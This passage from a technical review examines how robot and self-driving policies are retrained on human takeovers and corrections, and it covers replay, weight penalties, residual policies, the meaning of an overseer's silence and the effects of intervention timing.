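Kazoom and colleagues give 84.73% in one place and 90.72% in another for what looks like the same comparison, training on paraphrased examples. That gap is larger than any in the table above, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, all six versions of their method scored above 90% when trained on failures alone, so the basic finding doesn't depend on a single run.

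### Corrections mixed with earlier data

Adding old training data to the new is called replay. In *RECALL*, full replay raised success on the targeted tasks from 32.0% to 49.2%. It also appears to have raised success on the five other tasks, from 87.6% to 95.6%, but that gain is probably mostly luck.

For each method, Karli and Fitzgerald report the saved version of the model with the highest overall success, which they chose using the same runs that produced its score. The 20 saved versions for full replay averaged 42.7% success on the targeted tasks and 88.3% on the others. The gain on the targeted tasks therefore remains when all versions are averaged, while success on the other tasks stayed about the same as before training.

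The replay and recoveries-only models differed in how they scaled their inputs and movements, as well as in their training data. Both used statistics computed from training data, but the replay model's were recomputed for the new mixture, while the recoveries-only model kept the old ones, which Karli and Fitzgerald expected to limit the damage. With recomputed statistics, the recoveries-only model failed every run of every task at all three points where they tested it. With the old statistics, replay reached only 61.6% overall. Replay did better than recoveries alone with either set of statistics, but most of its gain on the targeted tasks depended on recomputing them.

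The choice of old data to replay also matters. When Karli and Fitzgerald replayed only the old demonstrations of the targeted tasks, the model succeeded in 83.6% of runs on the other five tasks. That is four points below the starting model, a gap that chance could explain with 250 runs for each model. It is also 6.4 points below the result of replaying old data for all ten tasks, and that gap is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03). They conclude that replay has to cover whatever the model should keep. If all of the safety driver's takeovers happened in town, the developers would still need to replay motorway driving.

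Replay can also keep a policy from learning the corrections, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy will perform as well as before. Xu and colleagues retrained their policies from scratch on the 150 old demonstrations and the 50 new episodes together. Averaged over the three kinds of data, success fell by 1.67 points on the book task and rose by 5 on the belt task. The retrained policies moved steadily but learned little from the corrections, which the researchers attribute to the much larger share of old data. When the corrections were takeovers, success on the belt task fell from four trials in 20 to none.

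### Small steps and weight penalties

Replay requires the old data, which developers who start from someone else's model may not have. They can instead limit how far training moves the parameters. The crudest way is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Karli and Fitzgerald cut it to between a hundredth and a thousandth of its usual value.

Elastic weight consolidation is more selective. It adds a penalty to the training loss for changing parameters that the old skills depend on:

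$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data and $\theta_{0,j}$ is the starting value of parameter $j$. The weight $F_j$ is large if small changes to that parameter would strongly affect the model's predictions on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Computing $F_j$ requires some old data, but developers can discard it afterward.

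Both methods kept success on the five other tasks above 90%, apparently because the model hardly changed. The best low-learning-rate version, from step 100, succeeded in 314 runs against the starting model's 299, a difference well within chance. With the penalty, the model succeeded in 80 of 250 runs on the targeted tasks, the same number as before fine-tuning. Training with the penalty also used the very low learning rate, so we can tell little from these results about what the penalty does by itself.

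Karli and Fitzgerald also combined the penalty with replay of the targeted tasks only, hoping the penalty would protect the tasks that the replay left out. Some versions held up early in training, but many deteriorated later.

### Hard scenes and easy roads

Driving researchers have studied the related question of what happens when a planner trains mostly on difficult scenes. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) divided more than five million ten-second clips from Waymo's fleet into ten equal groups by difficulty, measured as a model's estimate of how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in the scene. The clips show competent driving throughout, so they are not corrections, but they do show the effect of a lopsided mixture even when every action in it is good.

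The planner trained on the hardest tenth collided in 1.23% of test clips, against 1.50% for one trained on a random tenth. Its overall failure rate was also slightly lower, at 3.10% against 3.28%. But on the easier clips it did no better than the random-tenth planner and sometimes worse, especially at following the route and staying on the road. It also covered only 78% of the distance the expert drove, against 81% for the random-tenth planner, which might mean it had become hesitant.

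A milder scheme had the same weakness. It used clips from every group but, going by the published weights, took about 57% of them from the hardest tenth and 2% from the easiest. A gradual schedule worked best. It started with equal shares and moved towards harder clips until the hardest tenth supplied about 35%. The resulting planner had the lowest failure rate, 2.92%, and still drove well on easy clips, even though only about 1% of its clips came from the easiest tenth by the end of training, less than under the milder scheme. This suggests that training on the full range early matters, perhaps more than the final mixture.

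Training on difficult scenes can make a driving policy too cautious or too aggressive on easy roads. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), scenes that are too hard give a policy no useful signal about how to avoid an accident, and training on them can make it drive far too cautiously. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), a planner tuned on a mixture of regular and accident-prone scenes collided much less often in the accident-prone ones but drove too aggressively in regular traffic.

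Training on corrections does not necessarily make a policy better or worse in ordinary situations. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), an agent trained on gradually harder traffic completed 77% of its route in normal traffic, compared with 67% for an agent trained with a rival method. Both agents trained on deliberately difficult traffic, so the comparison does not show how well either would have driven after training only on ordinary traffic.

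### Corrections in a separate module

Developers can also leave the original policy unchanged and train a small second policy, which Xu and colleagues call a residual policy, to adjust its output. In their system, the original policy plans a sequence of positions about once a second. The residual policy runs 50 times a second and adds a small change to each planned position. The full version also uses readings from a force sensor and sets how hard the robot should push.

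A table in the workshop version of the paper gives the success rate over 20 trials for each combination of data and training method.

| Training method | Books, takeovers | Books, nudges | Belt, takeovers | Belt, nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining on everything | 40% | 55% | 0% | 25% |
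| Residual policy without force | 50% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| Residual policy with force | 55% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The residual policies avoided the collapse that followed fine-tuning. Their lowest score was one success below the base policy's. The impressive results, 100% and 70%, came from combining the residual policy with force sensing and nudges, neither of which the usual takeover setup provides. Without the force sensor, the residual policy beat retraining in three of the four columns and lost in the fourth. That is encouraging, but with 20 trials per score it is weak evidence that the separate module itself made the difference.

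Freezing the base policy doesn't guarantee that ordinary behaviour stays the same, because the residual policy is active in ordinary states too. If it has seen only corrections, it may add one where none is needed. Xu and colleagues therefore included data from ordinary states in both tasks. For the books, they included the steps that nobody had corrected and labelled them with a change of zero. For the belt, the demonstrator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes, and every step of those episodes counted as a correction, even where the change was tiny or zero.

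A residual policy can also deteriorate over repeated updates. Xu and colleagues trained one on 20 episodes, then updated it three times, each after ten more episodes. People had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time because it inserted the robot's fingers too high. A single round of training on the same amount of data gave the 100% in the table. In the staged version, each new batch came from a robot already running the previous residual policy, so the situations kept changing during training.

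To fix the planner that had become too aggressive, its designers kept one group of settings for regular traffic and another for dangerous scenes, and trained a component to choose between them from the last two seconds of traffic. They report 14.3% fewer collisions in difficult scenes than with the original planner, and no loss in regular ones. The approach depends on recognising danger from what the sensors have just recorded, so it would not help a car that cannot detect the kerb.

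### Measuring ordinary performance

Very few studies have collected corrections from human overseers, retrained a policy on them, and reported its performance in ordinary situations before and after. *RECALL* reports before-and-after scores, but it has no human overseer and covers only simulation and one family of models. Its five non-targeted tasks are only a rough stand-in for ordinary states, because the easy opening of a targeted task is also an ordinary state. Xu and colleagues used human corrections but report success only on the tasks they were trying to fix.

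Several driving studies separate ordinary scenes from difficult ones. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests each policy on 100 unmodified recordings of real traffic and on collision versions of the same scenes. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning on everything the car does with imitation of an expert program during takeovers. On held-out scenes, its policy succeeded 88.4% of the time in normal traffic and 79.6% in dangerous traffic, compared with 83.8% and 63.8% for the best rival method. These figures compare different methods, so they don't show whether the takeovers improved or harmed ordinary driving in a given policy.

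Kazoom and colleagues build the right comparison into their training procedure. After each round, they subtract the new model's score on a validation set of ordinary examples from the old model's score, and count any loss as forgetting:

$$\Delta_{\text{forget}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{score}_{\text{old}} - \text{score}_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

For a robot or a car, developers could take ordinary test situations from parts of the logs where nobody intervened, and set them aside before collecting corrections. They would then run the old and new policies from the same starting points. To measure how much of any loss comes from further training of any kind, they could train a third policy on an equal amount of ordinary demonstrations instead of corrections.

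Success rates don't measure needless braking, so a useful test would also record braking, progress and smoothness. Averages can also hide losses on individual tasks. In one of the *RECALL* replay runs, a task outside the targeted five went from 49 successes in 50 to none between two saved versions of the model, while the average for its group was still 68.8%. A run that used only complete demonstrations had a similar drop, though the task later recovered, so corrections don't cause every sudden loss. Such drops are a good reason to report each task separately and to choose the final version using different test runs from those that produce the published score.

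Small losses in ordinary situations take many runs to detect. With 250 runs per policy and a success rate near 88%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about nine percentage points, and a much lower chance of detecting a fall of four. If a policy already succeeds 98% of the time, detecting a drop to 96% takes about 1,100 runs of each policy. That drop would double the number of failures in the situations the policy encounters most.

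## What can be learned from the moments when nobody steps in?

In the 10,000-step example, the safety driver controls the car for 395 steps and the car drives itself for the other 9,605. Human-gated DAgger discards those 9,605 steps, but developers can use them in two ways. They can train the new policy to copy the car's actions in those steps, which keeps it close to the old policy wherever the old policy drove and requires no assumption about what the driver was thinking. They can also treat the lack of intervention as the driver's judgement that the car was driving acceptably, but that works only if the driver was watching, noticed mistakes and acted on them in time.

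Copying people's corrections has clearly improved policies on several robot-arm tasks. Learning from the moments when nobody steps in has also helped, most visibly by making ordinary driving smoother, but these moments are weaker evidence than corrections because people let many mistakes pass.

### Copying the old policy

Mandlekar and colleagues call their method Intervention Weighted Regression. It is behavioural cloning on both kinds of data, with extra weight on the corrections. The training data then has the density

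$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_I$ and $\rho_R$ are the number of times a state and action occur together in the corrections and in the autonomous data. The weight of each correction, $\alpha$, is the number of autonomous samples divided by the number of corrections, so the corrections and the autonomous data each make up half of the total weight in training. With 9,000 autonomous samples and 1,000 corrections, each correction gets a weight of 9. For the safety driver's car, the weight would be about 24.

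Corrections make up 4% of the car's steps, and the method raises them to 50% of each batch, so this reweighting does not restore the original mix of states. The other half of each batch protects ordinary driving, since it consists mostly of ordinary states labelled with the car's own actions.

A policy cannot learn much from its own actions, since it already produces them. They start to matter when training on the corrections changes how the policy behaves on a quiet road. The error on the autonomous samples then rises, and reducing it moves the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar effect, but it penalises changes to parameters rather than to actions. Training on the autonomous samples preserves faults as well as skills, so if the car brakes a little late at every junction, the next policy will probably do so too.

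Mandlekar and colleagues justify the anchor by treating the overseer as someone who edits the dataset. The ideal edited dataset solves

$$q = \arg\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[\log R(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of runs that the current policy produces. The first term favours successful runs. The second, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, penalises data that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. Training on corrections alone ignores that penalty.

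They tested the method in simulation. In the threading task, a robot arm picks up a rod and inserts it into a ring that moves if the rod hits it. In the coffee task, it picks up a pod, inserts it into a machine and closes the lid. Operators watched a video stream in a browser. To take over, they held down a button on a smartphone and moved the phone to steer the arm. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and collected three rounds of corrections. One operator did the threading task and three did the coffee task.

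| Training data | Threading | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations (base policy) | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Demonstrations and corrections (human-gated DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All data, unbalanced | 74.7% | not reported |
| All data, balanced | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The methods received about the same amount of additional human-controlled data. In threading, adding the autonomous data without balancing it helped early on but did no better in the end than leaving it out. After one round, human-gated DAgger, which leaves out the autonomous data, was still at 57.3%, no better than the base policy, while the unbalanced version had reached 76.0% and the balanced version 84.0%.

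These scores are averages over three training runs. They are all somewhat optimistic because each run's score comes from its best saved version. The comparison may also be confounded, because each method's policies made different mistakes and so led to different corrections, and the balanced method might have collected better ones.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, Mandlekar and colleagues trained the methods on one another's final datasets. In the coffee task, balanced training reached 85.6% on the data collected with human-gated DAgger, compared with 69.6% for human-gated DAgger itself. Human-gated DAgger reached only 71.6% on the balanced method's data. Nearly all the gain therefore came from how the balanced method used the data.

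The threading results are less clear. Balanced training again did well on the human-gated DAgger data, reaching 87.3%, but unbalanced training did almost as well on the balanced method's own data, reaching 86.0%. The corrections in that data seem to have been better, so the exact weight hardly mattered.

### Repeating ten corrections or making a thousand

A larger weight trains the policy on the same corrections more often but adds no new situations. In *IntervenGen*, Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) compared this weighting with generating new corrections from old ones. They first trained a policy on 1,000 synthetic demonstrations with accurate object positions. Then they added errors of a few centimetres to the position readings, and a person corrected ten of the resulting runs.

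Their system turns the ten corrections into a thousand as follows.

1. It sets up a new scene with a new error in the position reading.
2. The policy runs until it makes a mistake, which the system detects from unexpected contact.
3. The system picks one of the ten human recoveries at random and shifts it to the object's true position.
4. The arm moves in a straight line to the start of the shifted recovery and replays it.
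5. If the task succeeds, the system keeps the recovery as training data and drops the mistake that led to it.

| Data added to the base demonstrations | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Ten corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Ten corrections, sampled as often as the base data | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,000 synthetic corrections, mistakes not regenerated | 86% | 52% | 42% |
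| 1,000 synthetic corrections | 98% | 70% | 80% |

Weighting the ten corrections more heavily helped a little on two tasks. On the coffee task, successes fell from five to three out of 50 runs, which is no real difference. Hoque and colleagues think the policy overfitted to the ten examples. The synthetic corrections did far better, and 12 to 38 percentage points of their success depended on letting the policy make its own mistakes in each new scene. So autonomous runs also help reveal where a policy goes wrong, even when nobody copies its actions.

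Synthetic corrections are less effective than the same number of human ones. In two-piece assembly, 100 human corrections gave 46% success and 100 synthetic ones gave 24%. But the 100 human corrections took 29.9 minutes to collect, while the ten human corrections used to generate the synthetic data took 3.6 minutes.

Another test measured performance in familiar situations before and after training on human corrections. The robot had to place a nut on a peg, and the nut's handle could be on either side. The base policy succeeded every time with the familiar shape and never with the other. Adding ten human corrections kept the success rate at 100% with the familiar shape and raised it to 6% with the other. With synthetic corrections, the success rates were 92% and 88%. The drop from 50 successes to 46 with the familiar shape could be chance (p = 0.12), and for most purposes the gain with the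 other shape would outweigh it.

The method depends on knowing the true object positions while generating data, on rigid objects, and on recoveries that still work after being moved. These conditions suit a task with a peg on a table, but a car's recovery from a kerb is harder to move to another road, where the traffic would react differently.

### Leaving out the moments before a takeover

Intervention Weighted Regression copies all the autonomous data, including the car's drift towards the kerb. Liu and colleagues remove that part. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into four classes and gives every sample in class $c$ the weight

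$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the recorded data and $P^*(c)$ is the share they want it to have in training. Corrections get half, and the steps just before a takeover get nothing. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the remaining autonomous data fills the rest. Suppose a robot's data has the following mix.

| | Demonstrations | Corrections | Just before a takeover | Other autonomous data |
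|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded data | 10% | 10% | 5% | 75% |
| Share in training | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.53 |

The excluded stretch is 15 steps long. This is about two seconds, the average time their operator took to react.

Liu and colleagues tested two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods, which included Intervention Weighted Regression. In the two simulated tasks, performance fell when they treated the steps before a takeover like any other autonomous data. Performance peaked when corrections made up half of the training, and they suggest that too large a share reduces the variety of the data. But each task had a single operator, and the real-robot scores come from one training run per method and 32 trials.

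They also tried limiting the memory to 500 runs, out of more than 3,000 in one simulated task and more than 1,600 in the other. When they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first, the results matched or beat those from keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the runs with the most interventions first did worse. Much of the autonomous data therefore seems redundant, at least for task success. But the runs they kept still contained plenty of uneventful motion between interventions, so this doesn't show that a policy can do without ordinary data.

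### A garment-folding recipe from 2026

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) reports similar weights for an entry in a competition for two-armed robots that fold clothes. The entry won the simulation round against 61 other teams and came second in the real-robot final, with 865 points to the winner's 895. The weights come from the final, whereas the simulation entry relied mainly on reinforcement learning, partly because correcting a simulated robot by hand proved too difficult.

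On the real robot, Larchenko took over when a fold started to go wrong, fixed it and handed control back. Frames from these corrections were the most likely to be selected for training. Autonomous frames far from any takeover were less likely to be selected, and in the five seconds before a takeover the chance fell gradually to zero. A gradual fall makes sense when nobody knows exactly where the mistake began. Larchenko calls the scheme a crude substitute for a learned estimate of how good each action was, which there was no time to build.

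Corrections were a minority of the training data. The organisers' 500 clean demonstrations made up 60% of each batch, simulated folds 10%, and Larchenko's own recordings the remaining 30%. Those recordings included 471 episodes with takeovers and 321 complete demonstrations.

Corrections can also differ from ordinary behaviour in speed. Larchenko's correction episodes took about twice as long as the organisers' demonstrations, because steering two arms by hand through a difficult fold is slow. The policy predicts how far to move in a fixed time, so training on these episodes at their original speed would have taught it to move slowly. Larchenko therefore played them at double speed during training.

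Larchenko collected most of the corrections from the hardest starting positions, but the garments in the final mostly started in easier ones. Looking back, Larchenko suspects that practising clean folds from easy positions would have scored higher. This is one competitor's guess, not tested by experiment, but one would expect such a loss when limited human time goes to corrections near the edge of failure. The system had very little ablation testing, so its ranking is not evidence that the weights in particular helped.

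### Silence as a constraint

The methods so far copy the robot's own actions. In Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues use silence differently. They learn a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. The overseer's behaviour places three kinds of constraint on that cost, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

- If the car took action $a$ and nobody stepped in, then $Q(s,a) \le B$.
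- If the car took action $a$ shortly before a takeover, then $Q(s,a) > B$.
- If the overseer took action $a$ during a takeover, then $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size:

$$\max(0,\,Q-B),\qquad \max(0,\,B-Q),\qquad \sum_{a'}\max\bigl(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\bigr)$$

Suppose $B$ is 0. An action that drew no takeover incurs a penalty of 0.4 if its learned cost is 0.4, and no penalty if its learned cost is −0.3. Once the cost is below $B$, the absence of a takeover has no further effect, and the policy can choose a different action with a lower cost. It can therefore stop doing something clumsy that the overseer tolerated, whereas a policy trained to copy the autonomous data would keep doing it.

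Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. They treated the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. All the methods started with very poor settings and one example drive.

| Method | Overseer's steps needed to stop colliding | Total steps needed | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never stopped (1,680 steps) | never stopped (1,680 steps) | 0.0090 |
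| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, but its final steering was 61% jerkier and it weaved along the route. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to a dataset of mostly abrupt recoveries. When training also used the periods without intervention, smooth stretches counted as acceptable and the swerves before takeovers counted as bad. The experiment was small, with one driver and one corner, and a single example drive did little to offset the skew towards recoveries. But jerky steering is what one would expect from copying emergency manoeuvres.

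The method needs an overseer whose standards are consistent and neither too strict nor too tolerant. In simulation, an overseer who stepped in at the slightest fault spent a lot of effort, and a very tolerant one taught the car little. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a neural network as the overseer. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states counted as good. The learner improved quickly at first, then plateaued. The method also assumes that takeovers come promptly, and Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that it makes no allowance for late ones.

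### A model of when people step in

A fixed threshold ignores the overseer's reasons for staying silent. A driver might do nothing because the car is driving well, because taking over is a nuisance, or because they expect the car to correct itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model these influences explicitly. In their model, the probability of a takeover in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\left[\ln \pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln \pi_h(a'\mid s)\right]-c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

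Here $\pi_h$ is the person's own policy and $\hat\pi$ is what they expect the robot to do. The difference between the logarithms measures how much better the person's action $a$ is than the robot's expected action $a'$. The constant $c$ represents the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the car is drifting towards the kerb. The safety driver would brake with probability 0.9 and coast with probability 0.1, and $c$ is 2. If the driver expects the car to coast, the value of braking over coasting is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.2$, and the model gives a 52% chance of a takeover. If the driver expects the car to brake, the chance is 2%. The car's actual next action doesn't affect the chance of a takeover, because the driver has to decide before seeing it. When the driver doesn't take over near the kerb, it may therefore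 show only that they expected the car to brake.

Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. The networks learn to predict at every step whether the person takes over, and during takeovers the policy also learns to match the person's action. When the person doesn't take over, training lowers the predicted chance of a takeover. It can do this by raising the policy's rating of the action the person expected from the robot, so these steps affect what the policy learns without requiring it to copy the robot directly.

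On a real robot that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while rival methods improved little. It also did well on four simulated tasks, but the simulated overseers decided when to intervene using the same model the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. The rivals also had no demonstrations to train on. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied some in one task, the rival imitation methods became competitive.

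A study with ten people is a better test of the model itself. The model predicted their takeovers more accurately than an ordinary neural-network classifier did, and more accurately than always guessing that no takeover would happen. But people were in control for roughly 30–40% of the time, so they intervened much more often than a safety driver who goes forty minutes without taking over.

The model looks only at the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people also consider what has just happened, and may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that people tend to step in after progress stalls, propose a rule based on the last $k$ steps. If $V^*(s)$ measures how promising a state is, recent progress is

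$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

The rule sets a fixed probability of a takeover when $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold, and a lower one otherwise. The researchers ranked six learning algorithms using simulated overseers that followed this rule, and the ranking exactly matched the one obtained with real people. Rankings from simulated overseers that reacted to the quality of the current action, or intervened at random, matched less well. The comparison did not include Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, and the researchers had tuned their own rule on human data.

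Their data also casts doubt on whether a correction shows the action the policy should prefer. Trained policies often favoured different actions from the ones people had taken in the same states. For example, a policy might grasp an object from the left where the person had grasped it from the right, although both ways worked. A method that infers strict preferences from corrections could mix two good strategies into a bad one.

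### Does silence mean approval?

How much silence reveals depends on how often the overseer catches mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of stretches of driving that contain a mistake, $h$ the chance that the overseer takes over when there is one, and $f$ the chance that they take over when there is not. Then

$$P(\text{mistake}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 5% of stretches contain a mistake and the driver takes over needlessly in 1% of the others.

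| Driver's chance of catching a mistake | Silent stretches that contain a mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 5.0% |

If an attentive driver doesn't step in, that is strong evidence that the car isn't making a mistake. A distracted driver's silence rules out little, and silence is no evidence if the driver is as likely to take over needlessly as to catch a mistake. The same driver can appear in more than one row, because their chance of stepping in depends on the mistake. They may catch 90% of drifts towards the kerb but almost never take over because the car brakes slightly late. Their silence then suggests that the car isn't drifting towards the kerb, but it is almost no evidence about whether the car is braking late.

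Examples of inattention and slow reactions are easy to find. When Zhu, Meger and Dudek collected their own driving data in simulation, the overseer sometimes failed to react in time, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. At other times the overseer saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. If it did, the overseer didn't take over, and the mistake would look like approved driving in the log. Excluding the few seconds before each takeover doesn't remove these mistakes, because no takeover followed them.

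The effect of trust is less clear. Zhu, Meger and Dudek expect people to become more tolerant as a policy improves, which would make silence less informative in later rounds. But *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people corrected a competent robot earlier than a less competent one, and after smaller average deviations from the task (about 0.005 versus 0.008 on the study's measure). Perhaps people expect less of a robot that often fails, and so could stay silent about a small error that they would correct in a more competent robot.

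Either way, as the policy changes, a developer who gives silence the same meaning in every round may misread it. The developer could measure $h$ directly by asking overseers to review a random sample of stretches in which nobody stepped in. People are poor at reconstructing the right steering angle from a video, but here they would only need to judge whether the driving was acceptable. Zhu, Meger and Dudek already ask the overseer how late each takeover was, but those answers cover only mistakes that led to a takeover.

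## How does the timing of an intervention change what it teaches?

Zhu, Meger and Dudek ask how late each takeover was because a late correction contains different information from a prompt one. In their example, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the overseer acts just before the crash, the recording shows how to miss the tree but may not show how to stay on the path. The robot will probably keep veering off and needing rescue until a takeover comes early enough to show how to correct the first small error.

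Suppose the safety driver's car drifts from the middle of the lane towards the kerb at 10 cm a second. A prompt driver takes over after three seconds, when the car is 30 cm off centre, and a slow driver after 12 seconds, when it is 120 cm off. The slow driver's recovery also passes through the 30 cm point, but by then the car is heading back to the middle of the lane, which makes it a different state. The slow driver's recording therefore has no example of what to do when the car is 30 cm off centre and still moving towards the kerb. A policy that copies this recording perfectly could drift to 120 cm every time and then swerve back.

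Late takeovers cover some states that prompt ones miss. A driver who always acts at 30 cm never demonstrates a recovery from 120 cm, which the car might need. Delay could conceivably make a policy more robust, then, as adding noise to training data can. Zhu and colleagues considered this possibility but found the opposite.

### The same amount of expert data at three delays

They tested the effect of delay on a simulated human-shaped robot. It is too hard for people to control, so a trained expert policy $\pi^*$ supplied the corrections and a program decided when to take over. The program added up the squared differences between the learner's actions and the expert's over the last $w$ steps, and it stepped in when

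$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}\lVert \pi(s_i)-\pi^*(s_i)\rVert^2 > \alpha$$

A low threshold $\alpha$ represents an attentive overseer, and a high threshold represents a distracted one. Even a distracted overseer reacts at once to a single error that exceeds the threshold.

With equal amounts of expert data, human-gated DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when delays were short, 3,714 when they were average and 3,343 when they were long. Episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. The reward gap between short and long delays is more than twice the standard deviation of either score, but the gap between average and long delays is less certain because it is close to one standard deviation.

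The expert was a program, so its corrections were equally skilled however late they started. The test therefore isolates the effect of delay, but it leaves out other ways a distracted person's corrections might differ from an attentive person's.

### Getting more from late takeovers

A long delay before an intervention makes it hard to tell which action caused the trouble. If the mistake happened 30 steps earlier, many of the steps since then may have been fine. When Zhu and colleagues used Expert Intervention Learning and marked all 30 as bad, the resulting policy did poorly.

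Their own method asks the overseer to rate each takeover on a four-point scale:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake, for example one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
4. It had already crashed, or the overseer could no longer prevent the run from ending.

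Overseers can give these ratings after all the data is in. The ratings estimate the threshold $\alpha$, so the method can use them to compare stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3 and another had no takeover at level 2, the first stretch's errors must have added up to more than 3 and the second's to less than 2, so the first was worse. The method does not compare a stretch that ended in a takeover at level 1 with one that had no takeover at level 3, because either could be worse.

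A neural network then learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state and action. If $C_i$ is the sum of these costs over stretch $i$, the network's probability that stretch $i$ is worse than stretch $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

With total costs of 4 and 2, for example, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities agree with the comparisons. An action that often comes before takeovers and seldom occurs in quiet stretches should end up with a high cost, while harmless actions that happen to fall in the same window should not.

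The policy then learns to copy the overseer during takeovers and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. So the car can get a training signal at the 30 cm point, even though no one took over there.

The comparisons alone do not constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the overseer's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this step, 99% of test runs on their highway task ended early.

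In that task, people supervised a car in a simple simulation of a four-lane road with traffic. A run ended early if the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Runs that ended early | Distance travelled | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with delay ratings | 34% | 928 | 2.23 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 85% | 510 | 2.34 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 130 | 2.77 |

The distances and speeds are in the simulator's units. The car trained with Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest but never finished a run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that the expert approves of any action they don't interrupt, which is often false when the expert takes over late.

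Some of the new method's advantage came from extra data, because it also used unsupervised runs in which every crash automatically got a rating of 4. Without those runs, 50% of its test runs ended early. In another version, Zhu and colleagues replaced the overseers' ratings with the delay they had asked the overseers to aim for. The share of test runs that ended early rose to 58%, still well below the 85% for human-gated DAgger.

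The gains were smaller on other roads. At a roundabout, the car completed 72% of runs, against 61% with human-gated DAgger, and 24% of runs ended early instead of 36%. At an intersection where it had to turn left across traffic, it completed 51% of runs, against 52%. There, 40% of runs ended early instead of 45%, a difference of little more than one standard deviation. Other cars in this simulation sometimes crash into one another and block the road, which limits how many runs any policy can complete.

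When trained only on late corrections, the method earned a reward of 3,863 on the simulated humanoid. This closed about 63% of the gap between human-gated DAgger's scores with long and short delays, though these scores vary a good deal. Delay ratings may therefore recover part of the performance lost when a person takes over late, but taking over sooner still gave better results.

### Taking over when the missing skill is needed

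An overseer can also take over too early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* with a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place. They changed the position in which the arm had to grasp the object, so that grasping was the step that needed new training. They then collected data from an expert who took over at one of six fixed times and finished the task. Finally, they fine-tuned copies of the same vision-language-action model on equal numbers of expert actions.

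The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert took over immediately and in 78% when the expert took over at step 80. An immediate takeover is a complete demonstration, so much of the data shows how to open the drawer. By step 80 the robot has done more of the task itself, so a larger share of the expert's actions show the grasp.

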